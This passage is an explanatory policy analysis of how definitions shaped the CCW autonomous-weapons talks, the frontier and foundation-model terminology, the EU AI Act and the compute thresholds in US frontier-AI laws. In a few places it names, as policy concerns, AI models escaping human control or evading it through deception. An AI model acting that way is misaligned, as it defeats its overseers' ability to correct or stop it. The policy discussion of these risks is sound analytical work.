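The ICRC and the US also used "identify" differently. For the ICRC, it meant drawing up a target profile or list to put into the machine, which people usually do, while "select" meant matching a particular person or object to that profile. For the US, "identify" meant perceiving something as a possible target, which the machine has to do to select or hit anything. Adding "identify" to the definition therefore excludes very few weapons under the US meaning, but under the ICRC's it could exclude most of the weapons that worried the ICRC. A Ukrainian technical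 expert wanted "select" to come first, since a system picks something out and only then works out whether it is friend or enemy.

The December 2025 draft required a weapon to perform all three functions to meet the definition. To limit how much this narrowed the definition, the draft added clause A, under which a weapon still counted if a human operator had set the parameters of the target. Norway later called the three-function test a big concession that it could accept because of clause A. But by June 2026 the draft also excluded any system for which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Norway considered this a marked step back.

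Pakistan pointed out that armies define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks of this type" is a group, then a commander who enters that description has determined the group, and the new sentence cancels clause A. The machine could search for tanks for days, choosing each one itself, and still fall outside the definition. The chair proposed "specific group of targets" to tighten the wording. The ICRC, Norway, Switzerland and others wanted "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target. The chair said he had deliberately rejected that order because it would make "group" superfluous, and Japan saw the same problem. Mexico proposed deleting "group".

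Delegations also disagreed about how to treat the time between launch and strike. Brazil accepted that "fire and forget" missiles should be excluded from the definition, since they fly briefly and the operator knows what the situation will be when they arrive. A munition that waits for hours or days is different, even if a person chose its target, because the circumstances may have changed. The chair then added that people must also determine "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text because fewer weapons would qualify for the exclusion, and Turkey objected for the same reason. Singapore pointed out that nobody firing an ordinary torpedo knows the exact moment it will strike. Britain preferred "circumstances", and the US preferred "the timing of the attack".

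Norway said that the relationship between the two sentences was unclear and that it regarded this as constructive ambiguity to be dealt with later. Such ambiguity is a reasonable way to finish a report, but in a binding treaty it would let two armies with identical munitions reach opposite conclusions about whether the rules applied to them. The adopted opening sentence keeps the three-function test, with "identifying, selecting, and engaging" joined by "and".

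### Where the weapon ends

A modern weapon may rely on a radar on one vehicle, software on a second and a launcher on a third. The 2024 draft referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and components, and Sierra Leone objected that this might mean a single physical unit. Brazil cited a ship's close-in defence gun, which depends on the ship's separate radar. The December 2025 draft therefore used the term "functionally integrated", meaning the parts could be in different places as long as they worked as one system.

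Russia wanted to include such dispersed systems and was flexible about how. Israel thought the phrase would cover any outside source of information that happened to help, and suggested "their integral technological components" instead. The US proposed a longer formula about integrated functions, and Britain said that "functionally integrated" had no understood definition. On 31 August the chair replaced that term with "operate together", which he said conveyed the same meaning in simpler language. Most delegations that commented were content, though Bangladesh expected uncertainty about networks and the United Arab Emirates thought the old term was more precise.

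Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the meaning did change. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be said to operate together. In a network where sensors and computers take turns finding and checking targets, the boundary of the weapon could change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon by itself might then need the legal review that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The phrase that delegates accepted most easily may therefore have widened the scope more than any they disputed. Sari doesn't claim that states intended this, and Australia, for one, had said that it did not want to capture software that merely supplies information.

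### Five systems and three definitions

Five systems illustrate what the wording changes in practice. The first is a sentry gun that detects people and shoots them without human approval. The second is a munition that searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives at their source. The third is a drone that searches for vehicles and stops their engines with an electromagnetic pulse, but carries nothing lethal. The fourth is an armed drone whose operator picks each target on a screen. The fifth is software that recommends targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack.

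For the ICRC definition, only the two critical functions matter. The last column applies the opening sentence of the September 2026 paragraph by itself.

| System | ICRC definition | December 2025 draft | September 2026 opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun | In | In | In |
| Radar-seeking munition | In | In | In, if it can kill |
| Vehicle-disabling drone | In | Arguable | Out |
| Drone with operator-chosen targets | Out | Out | Out |
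| Target-recommending software | Out | Out | Out alone; possibly a component |

The sentry gun and the operator's drone are easy to classify, and a decade of argument did not change their categories. A sentry gun that waited for a guard to approve each shot would move into the drone's category.

The dispute over "identify" affects whether the definition covers the radar-seeking munition. Engineers programmed the signals into it, so in the ICRC's vocabulary people did the identifying. The December draft still covers it under clause A. September's text covers it only if "identify" has the American meaning, by which the munition identifies a radar when it detects one. Its warhead can presumably kill the radar's crew, so it passes the test of lethality. The exclusion debated in August would make coverage depend on how the munition is used. A commander who sends it against the three radars of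 a particular battery has probably determined a specific group of targets. If Pakistan and the ICRC are right, a commander who sends it against any radar of a certain model has not, but the August wording didn't settle the point.

The vehicle-disabling drone shows how the phrase "loss of life" changes what a definition covers. The ICRC's definition includes the drone because it selects and attacks targets. The December draft could be read either way. Its opening sentence does not require the weapon to be able to kill, but clause B refers to a *lethal* system used in a non-lethal way, and this drone is not lethal. September's sentence excludes the drone, but would include it if it also carried a grenade, even if its owners only ever used the pulse.

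The software recommends targets but does not engage them, so it falls outside all three definitions as long as the officer really decides. If the army connects it to a launcher that fires on its recommendations, the software and launcher together are an autonomous weapon. Classification is harder when the same software advises officers in one place and feeds an automatic launcher in another on the same day. Under Sari's reading of "operating together", the software could count as a component of an autonomous weapon whenever it is capable of feeding a launcher.

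The laws of war apply to every attack, whatever system is used, as France stressed in August. A weapon outside the definition can therefore still be unlawful, but it is exempt from the additional measures. In the December draft, these included limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, a way to deactivate it in time, and training for the people responsible for it.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

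The September report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work. The chair presented it at a preparatory meeting later that month as "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it wanted the elements to become the basis of a negotiation. China hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

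Support for negotiations had been growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. The African group took the same position at the final session. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. The committee chair, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol at the end.

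The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account, though it sympathises with the treaty's supporters and relies in part on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening other delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what the term meant. Supporters then gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the text still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate"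 and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

The remaining mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It leaves open whether the instrument will bind anyone or prohibit anything. A later CCW meeting could still turn it into a protocol, but any state could prevent that. Løvold blames both the US and Russia for weakening the text during the week, although the specific objections he describes from the last night are all Russian.

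The lack of a treaty probably wasn't due to the lack of a definition. The states had adopted one by consensus in September, and nothing in these accounts suggests that paragraph 25 held up the talks on the final night. They argued over whether to negotiate and whether to prohibit. These disputes over wording reflected a clear disagreement about policy. Russia had said in September that it saw no need for new rules, and it refused language that implied otherwise.

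The definition may have mattered earlier, because delegations spent years working on it and using it to delay. Ireland had called the search for a watertight version futile, and Pakistan had complained that the group tried to perfect every word before agreeing on anything else. Better drafting might have saved time, but it probably would not have changed Russia's answer. Russia had already got most of what it wanted in the opening sentence of paragraph 25, including the reference to death and the coverage of dispersed systems, and it still would not accept the word "negotiate".

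## "Foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI"

Diplomats in Geneva argued for more than a decade about what one name meant, but officials dealing with large AI models had three names to choose from. All three entered official drafts or policy within about two years. People often use them interchangeably, as Maas notes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, but the EU chose "general-purpose AI" for its AI Act and Britain chose "frontier AI" for its summit.

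### What each term covers

"Foundation model" refers to how developers make a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to many tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, meaning that a computer generates the exercises from raw data, so nobody has to label it. Google's BERT, for example, learned by guessing missing words in sentences.

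The term "general-purpose AI model" describes a model by what it can do. The AI Act's definition, which Sun and colleagues quote, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It mentions large-scale self-supervised training only as an example, so a model made another way could qualify.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, whether a model counts as frontier AI depends on how it compares with its contemporaries.

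In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 fitted all three descriptions. It is still a general-purpose foundation model, but it stopped being a frontier model when better ones came out, even though it hadn't changed. BERT is a foundation model that can do little until somebody adapts it, so it would probably fail the EU's competence test for general-purpose AI. A model trained on a huge variety of protein sequences can also be a foundation model, but it is useful only for biology.

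Some dangerous software fits none of these terms. Researchers once used a narrow drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

The list of "frontier" models also goes out of date within months. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, named seven that qualified in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Legislators have looked for more stable definitions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" with the "dual-use foundation models" in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Both terms are meant to cover the most advanced models, but they are not synonyms, and the EU's is probably much broader.

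### Stanford's name and its critics

Stanford University launched its Center for Research on Foundation Models in August 2021, along with a 212-page report. The centre's members had spent several weeks debating what to call these models. They held a tournament between candidate names, and the losers included "polymodel", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model" (Bommasani and Liang, 2021, *Reflections on Foundation Models*). "Large language model" was too narrow because some of the models work with images or molecules. According to the report, "general-purpose model" hid the fact that the model is unfinished. The group also preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky.

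Many colleagues thought the name made the technology sound better than it was. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the centre's first workshop that the models were "castles in the air". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the branding a "PR stunt" that made the models seem an inevitable part of any future AI.

*Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) quotes both men and adds that programmers can build on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files almost perfectly every time, whereas GPT-3 was far less reliable. When Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it had the person drink the mixture and die. Later models have long been able to handle examples like this, but the complaint about reliability still applies because even very capable models make mistakes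 that nobody would accept from a file system.

Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute had a more political objection, calling the new name "an attempt at erasure" in an interview with Tech Brew (*At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021). In December 2020, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on large language models. Whittaker said that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history.

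Bommasani and Liang accepted that this could happen, but they thought the name made existing criticisms more serious, because a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it. The Stanford report makes the same point about adapted models, which inherit the defects of the model underneath. The critics were probably right that the name made the technology sound better than it was, but the name also helped to justify regulating the companies that made it. A regulator who inspects only finished products may have to find the same fault hundreds of times, while one who inspects the underlying model might find it once.

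### How "frontier" came to mean danger

"Frontier AI" was originally a neutral or even complimentary term. The earliest examples in *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the term's history, date from 2018, and several are from Chinese news sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to work on frontier AI. In 2019, Chinese researchers writing about finance counted expert systems, a technique from the 1970s, as a frontier technology.

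The meaning changed in July 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and escaping human control. They gave three reasons why such models need rules of their own:

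- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them.
- Once a model is on the market, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse.
- Models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and possibly licences. It avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it for a wider class of systems. It also left out narrow programs, such as the one that found toxic molecules, arguing that more targeted laws should deal with those.

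This definition depends on how dangerous a model is, whereas the British one depends on how advanced it is compared with other models. A small company might build a model in 2030 that is far behind its competitors' but can still help somebody make a weapon, and that model would meet only the danger definition. The most advanced model of its day might also be fairly harmless. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models on sale in 2023 did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared. They connected danger and rank by advising regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models might be dangerous, and to look first at those trained with the most computing power. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

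AI companies helped shape the new meaning from the start. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and two listed Google DeepMind. Later that month, OpenAI and three other companies started the Frontier Model Forum and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excluded every model the four companies were selling at the time.

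Advocates of AI safety also discussed whether the word "frontier" would help them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on an effective altruism forum, was written for people trying to influence governments. It suggested that "frontier" was well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and cited President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a bill called the Endless Frontier Act. It also warned that one person associated the word with colonialism, and that using it might seem sympathetic to the industry. The post said that "superintelligence" sounded too much like science fiction, and that "highly capable foundation model" might be easier to understand for officials who had been following the AI Act.

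Two American political slogans are weak evidence of how legislators react to a word, and nobody had tested the word on legislators. The post does show that some advocates chose their terms partly for how an audience would receive them, though they also cared about accuracy. The post cautioned that models behind the frontier could also cause a catastrophe, and that more people would have access to them.

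### Should people stop saying "frontier AI"?

Gina Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI". Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier attack the frontier metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. They argue that in American history, talk of a frontier gave people permission to take things. Gold miners in 1840s California, for example, trespassed on public land and could still stake private claims to the minerals they found there. Sanders and Schneier think AI companies treat other people's copyrighted work in much the same way, and that these companies hope the legal system cannot keep up.

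The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that the word "frontier" did any harm. Developers were training models on copyrighted material well before they called them "frontier" models, so the metaphor can at most have made the practice look more respectable. The 2023 policy papers that used the word usually also proposed restrictions on the companies, including licences.

A more practical objection, similar to the one against compute thresholds, is that the term leaves out harms from less advanced software. Sexton, who supports regulating frontier models, gives scams, deepfakes and discrimination as examples. Agent platforms, which let a model operate a computer by itself, can also fall outside rules written for models.

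Defenders mostly accept this and reply that one law need not do everything. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that frontier regulation should be part of a broader set of policies, and that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that discrimination laws should apply to the people who use a system, as rules in Colorado and Illinois do, while frontier laws stay focused on exceptional dangers in how developers build models. This division makes sense if somebody also passes the other laws. But ministers and summits have limited time, and the British government gave most of its attention to frontier AI.

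### Britain renames its taskforce

Until 2023, British policy paid little attention to AI models themselves. The government's 2022 strategy was for existing regulators to supervise the use of AI lightly. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.

The taskforce's aims were broad at first. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised "vital AI safety research" and spoke of seizing "extraordinary opportunities". Hogarth, an investor, had recently written a newspaper article warning about "God-like AI", so his appointment as chair already suggested that safety would come first.

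On 7 September the taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report described its mission from the prime minister as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). For example, a system that became better at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and one that became better at biology could increase biological threats. The report gave these "frontier risks" as the reason for the new name. The minister told the UK Parliament that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating such risks.

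Officials therefore presented the name as a description of work already under way, and the timing supports them, since the funding, the chair's appointment and the safety research all came before it. The taskforce's work on opportunities became less prominent, but the news site UKTN (2023) still reported that the taskforce would advise on both risks and opportunities.

The renaming brought a new definition into government. On the day of the announcement, officials described frontier models as those whose dangerous capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". Making Science Public traced this wording to a July blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues, so it had gone from a research group to the government in two months. By October, within weeks of naming an institution after frontier AI, the government had switched to the definition based on rank, which doesn't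 mention danger.

### The agenda at Bletchley Park

The word "frontier" then affected the scope of an international meeting. When the UK government announced a summit on AI safety in June 2023, it proposed to discuss the risks of AI, including frontier systems. By 16 October, when it published the agenda for the first day, it was seeking a global consensus on "the risks of Frontier AI". Its main concerns were misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

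Jack Stilgoe, an academic who took part in the summit, objected that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that most of the risks under discussion were imaginary. He and others held a fringe event on subjects they thought the summit was neglecting, such as policing, workers' rights, education and the climate. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who had warned about killer robots in 2007, agreed, arguing that there was no evidence of an existential threat from AI and that looking for one distracted people from inaccurate and racially biased systems already in use by the police and courts.

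The phrase "frontier AI" was in print by 2018, so Stilgoe was wrong to believe that OpenAI had coined it. He was closer to the truth about the industry's influence, since OpenAI staff helped write the paper that gave the term its new meaning.

The agenda was also less narrow than its critics suggested. One round table on the first day covered elections, bias and global inequality. The UK government's discussion paper, published beforehand, had sections on societal harms and on the concentration of market power. But these subjects came up only in connection with the most advanced models. Neither a police force's facial recognition software nor an employer's program for sorting job applications is a frontier model, so the bias that worried Sharkey was outside the summit's scope even though "bias" was on the agenda.

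The word alone can't explain that choice, because ministers had decided to hold a summit on safety, and had picked Hogarth, before they adopted "frontier" as an official term. But adopting it gave them a simple reason to leave out ordinary software, and critics then had to argue against the term before they could raise their own subjects.

The practical results were modest. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration, according to the AI Safety Institute. The institute was the taskforce's permanent successor, and ministers renamed it again in 2025. *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, contrasts the talk of a historic turning point with what governments produced, mainly voluntary commitments and "light-touch" institutes. The word "frontier" shaped the institute and the summit, but it did not change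 any company's legal duties because Britain did not pass a law on frontier models.

### The AI Act changes its terms

In the EU, the terms came with legal duties. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. GPT-3, released the year before, had no particular intended purpose. A small firm that turned it into a program for sorting job applications would have carried all the duties, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

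Legislators added the term "general-purpose AI" to cover the whole chain from developer to final user, as *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains. The table shows how the duties changed with the terms.

| Text | Term | Duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | None | None, unless the system has a high-risk purpose |
| Council of member states, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Some of the high-risk requirements, once the Commission has decided how to apply them |
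| European Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Assess and reduce risks, check the training data, register the model |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation model | Follow a code of conduct and publish a description of the model, with no penalties at first |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model, with or without systemic risk | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; with systemic risk, also evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reporting |

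The Council's drafters first used the term "general purpose AI" to keep such systems out of the Act. Under their November 2021 text, putting one on the market did not by itself make it subject to the Act. A year later, the member states had reversed this and agreed to apply some requirements, but they postponed the details. Industry groups wanted a complete exclusion, as reported in a news article cited in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems (2023)*.

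OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. Parliament had another six months and wrote much stricter rules. It took the term "foundation model" and part of its definition from Stanford, including the phrase about training on broad data. Every developer of such a model would have to look for risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, regardless of the model's size or use.

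ChatGPT probably did more than the new term to bring about the stricter rules. But Stanford's researchers had already defined the term and given a reason to regulate the model as well as its uses, which must have made the drafting easier. Parliament also kept "general purpose AI system" as a separate category for systems that people could adapt to uses their makers had not designed them for.

By autumn, negotiators were discussing a compromise with heavier duties for only the most powerful foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules even for those. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. France and Germany had companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were trying to compete with American developers. The three governments used the same term as Parliament,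 "foundation model", but wanted nearly the opposite rules for it.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, while the reluctant governments got light duties for most models and codes of practice that companies could use to show they were complying. The Act used "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model", but it could have imposed the same duties under the old name.

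Two smaller changes in wording had more effect. The Council had written about general-purpose *systems*, while the final rules apply to *models*, so a developer has duties even if other companies build all the products. The phrase "with systemic risk" divided the models into two groups, which Parliament's text had not done. The law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than a set amount of computing power. The underlying test, however, is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is almost exactly how the British government defines "frontier AI".

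The division also changed which risks a developer must look for. Parliament would have required every developer of a foundation model to consider fundamental rights. Under the adopted Act, only developers in the upper group must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If a mid-sized model favours men when it ranks job applicants, the rules on models don't require its developer to correct that. The Act puts the duty on the company that turns the model into hiring software, as in the Commission's first draft in 2021.

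## "Frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" as legal definitions

Two definitions largely determine what a law on advanced AI covers. The first sets which models and companies the law applies to, usually by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in American laws and 10^25, a tenth as many, in the EU's AI Act. The second sets which harms those companies have to look for. American legislators now call these harms "catastrophic risks", while the AI Act's term is "systemic risks".

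### Where 10^26 came from

The American compute threshold began as a stopgap in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what the model could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, or evading human control through deception. There was no agreed way to test for these abilities. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

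President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then California's legislature had reused its compute threshold in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties, so the threshold can't have been his main objection.

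### Who is covered

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as models designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations. Apart from the compute threshold, this is close to Stanford's definition of a foundation model, so the term that the EU dropped is part of the American legal definition of "frontier model". The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

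New York adopted the same definition after revising its RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered distilled copies if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. A distilled copy is a model, usually smaller, that a developer trains to imitate the answers of a bigger one.

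Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity". That complaint is odd when applied to coverage, because a $100 million cost test is as specific as anything in California's law. The amendments she signed in March 2026 mostly made New York's law match California's. They also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with a revenue-based one, which narrowed the group with extra obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

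Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft had a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" in general. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has several tiers of developer and is still in committee.

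| Law or bill | Compute test | Revenue or spending test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None |
| RAISE Act, original version | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in computing; distilled copies over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
| SB 53 (California), amended RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
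| FRONTIER Act, from the Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Over three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending for the large tier; $5 billion and $10 billion for the very large tier |
| AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None |

The financial tests are meant to exempt small companies, but they exempt different ones. Suppose a laboratory has raised billions of dollars and spent them on a training run, but has no revenue yet. New York's original test would have made it a large developer because of its spending. Under the three state laws as they now stand, it would escape the heavier duties because it has no revenue, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country. It would also escape the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, which require both revenue and spending.

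Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, using more than 10^25 operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission, and may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its test results or number of users.

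### Counting the operations

Because training now happens in stages, a clear compute threshold must specify which stages count. A developer first pretrains a model on a huge amount of text, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success. California's definition counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Without that rule, a company could keep its pretraining run just under the limit and then do as much reinforcement learning as it liked without exceeding it.

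The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the law, also count the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate data. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the total there is probably 9 × 10^25, too low for the model to count as a frontier model. The European method gives 1.1 × 10^26, which would be high enough in California. Both totals are above the European threshold.

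Companies that modify other people's models are harder to classify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this definition could make a start-up a frontier developer even if it spent only a few thousand dollars adjusting a very large open model. A court would probably try to avoid that result. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines address the problem by normally giving a company that modifies a model the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

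### Four models

Suppose that one company, with plenty of revenue, trains four models.

- Model A takes 3 × 10^26 operations and several hundred million dollars' worth of computing.
- Model B takes 4 × 10^25 and is well behind the best of its day.
- Model C is a distilled copy of A. It takes 5 × 10^24 operations and costs $7 million.
- Model D takes 8 × 10^25, including reinforcement learning, and is among the best in the world in 2026.

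| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order's compute test | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Original RAISE Act | In | Out | In | Out |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act | In | Out | Out | Out |
| AI Act, systemic risk | In | In, unless the company rebuts it | Out, unless the Commission designates it | In |

Only the original RAISE Act had a rule aimed at models like C. Such a rule is reasonable because a distilled copy may gain many of the original's abilities at a small fraction of the cost. New York presumably set a minimum cost because developers constantly distil models to make them cheaper to run, and most of the results are harmless. The amended law adopted California's definition and so does not cover C.

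The more important cases are B and D, which the American laws treat identically even though B is mediocre and D is at the frontier in every ordinary sense. The AI Act also starts by treating them identically, but the company could try to show that B is far behind its rivals, an argument that would fail for D.

Models like D exist. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the statement that in many cases the models used "considerably less" and links to a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. So California's law would not cover these models, even with its broad rule for counting operations.

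This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the laws. According to one reply to the LessWrong post, the word "most" in the statement is consistent with the company's biggest models having used more compute. A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer and, if its revenue is high enough, has to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models. A rival that had trained only models like D would have no duties under SB 53.

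Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. An official who relied on those estimates would therefore have wrongly counted some of these models as above the threshold, and only the company knows the real figure.

Export controls on supercomputers had become overinclusive as hardware improved. The AI rule has become underinclusive instead, because better training methods let developers achieve the same ability with less computing. About three years after the executive order, "frontier model" in American law no longer matched what people in the industry mean by it.

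### Compute or capability?

Laws could instead define covered models by what they can do. The executive order tried this but fell back on a computing threshold, for reasons that still hold. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, so it can find out in advance whether the law applies. A threshold also exempts most universities and small firms without anyone having to examine their models. Capabilities, by contrast, only become clear later, and somebody has to test for them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because terms such as "loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself), and even biological and cyber capability, have no agreed evaluation methods. Under the framework, a government body would develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

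The California Legislature knew that the threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) would leave some models out. The bill includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or ones "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The drafters were thinking of weak models that become dangerous and don't seem to have expected strong models that need less computing.

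Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover D, but also B and many other models that nobody is worried about. The threshold would also have to be lowered again as methods improve. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature has to adopt them. Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November 2026 (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)), so the law may change soon.

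The FRONTIER Act has a worse problem, because it lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The Act requires the department to review the threshold at least every two years and set it so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but an official who concluded from Kaplan's statement that 10^26 was too high would have no authority to reduce it.

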